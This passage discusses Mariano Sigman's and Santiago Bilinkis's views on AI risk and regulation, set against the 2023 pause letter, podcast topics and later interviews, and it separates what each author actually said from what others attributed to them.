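Harari signed the pause letter, so this exchange was the closest the interview came to the subject. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, quotes the letter's complaint that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could understand. Counted from the letter's publication in March, the proposed six-month pause would have ended about three weeks before elDiario.es published Sigman's interview, which may be one reason the letter didn't come up.

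In his documented statements, Sigman doesn't discuss the letter, AI regulation, the power of AI companies or international rules. His views on danger don't show whether he would support a pause, since someone who thinks that machines will overtake people, but perhaps not soon, could want a pause to use the time well or think one premature.

*Artificial* might have filled the gap. In his review of the book, Miranda Baires cites the pause letter and a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who thought a pause wasn't enough and called for a shutdown. But he cites them to support his own remark that experts have already warned of catastrophic scenarios like the one in the book. He doesn't say that Sigman and Bilinkis discuss either text, let alone endorse one.

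When Sigman and Bilinkis write about who will "set the rules", they mean whether humans or machines will be in control. They don't take a position on legislation here. A reader could take the passage as an argument for strict laws while people can still make them, or as a reason to think such laws won't matter for long.

### Bilinkis on his own

Bilinkis has said more about these subjects. Around the time the book came out in Spanish, he talked with James Robinson for nearly an hour and a half on Robinson's podcast *Multiverses*. Robinson's outline of the conversation in *Santiago Bilinkis — Artificial Intelligence* includes the heading "we should be excited and afraid". At about the same time, Sigman advised Martínez Ron to have less fear and less admiration. Both men were warning against a one-sided reaction, but Bilinkis wanted people to feel more of both and Sigman wanted them to feel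 less.

Sigman and Bilinkis differed more in their choice of topics. The outline by Robinson, the host, lists a discussion of how powerful the business model of exploiting human weaknesses is, and why this must not happen with AI. Another heading is about whether "hacking the human love system" could be AI's greatest threat. These topics bring in companies and their incentives, whereas Sigman spoke of humans in general. The outline also mentions "AI bodyguards" against AI attacks, and the idea that OpenAI had created a kind of equilibrium by putting AI in many hands. Because the outline is the host's summary, it is better evidence of the topics than of Bilinkis's exact position.

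In October 2026 Bilinkis called AI the biggest technological change in history, in an interview that Fleiderman (2026) published as *Bilinkis sobre la IA* in the Argentine business outlet iProfesional. The following month he told Hadad that society still had time to debate limits that would curb harmful uses of AI and steer its development. His remark in that interview about who would set the rules for a more intelligent creature is almost exactly what he and Sigman had written in their eleventh chapter three years before.

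Calling for regulation is somewhat at odds with expecting the most intelligent species to make the rules. The most likely way to reconcile them is that laws would bind the companies building AI now, before any AI is more intelligent than humans. Sigman also signed the 2023 passage, so both men accepted the premise then. Only Bilinkis has publicly concluded that governments should regulate AI, and Sigman could accept the premise and still disagree with that conclusion.
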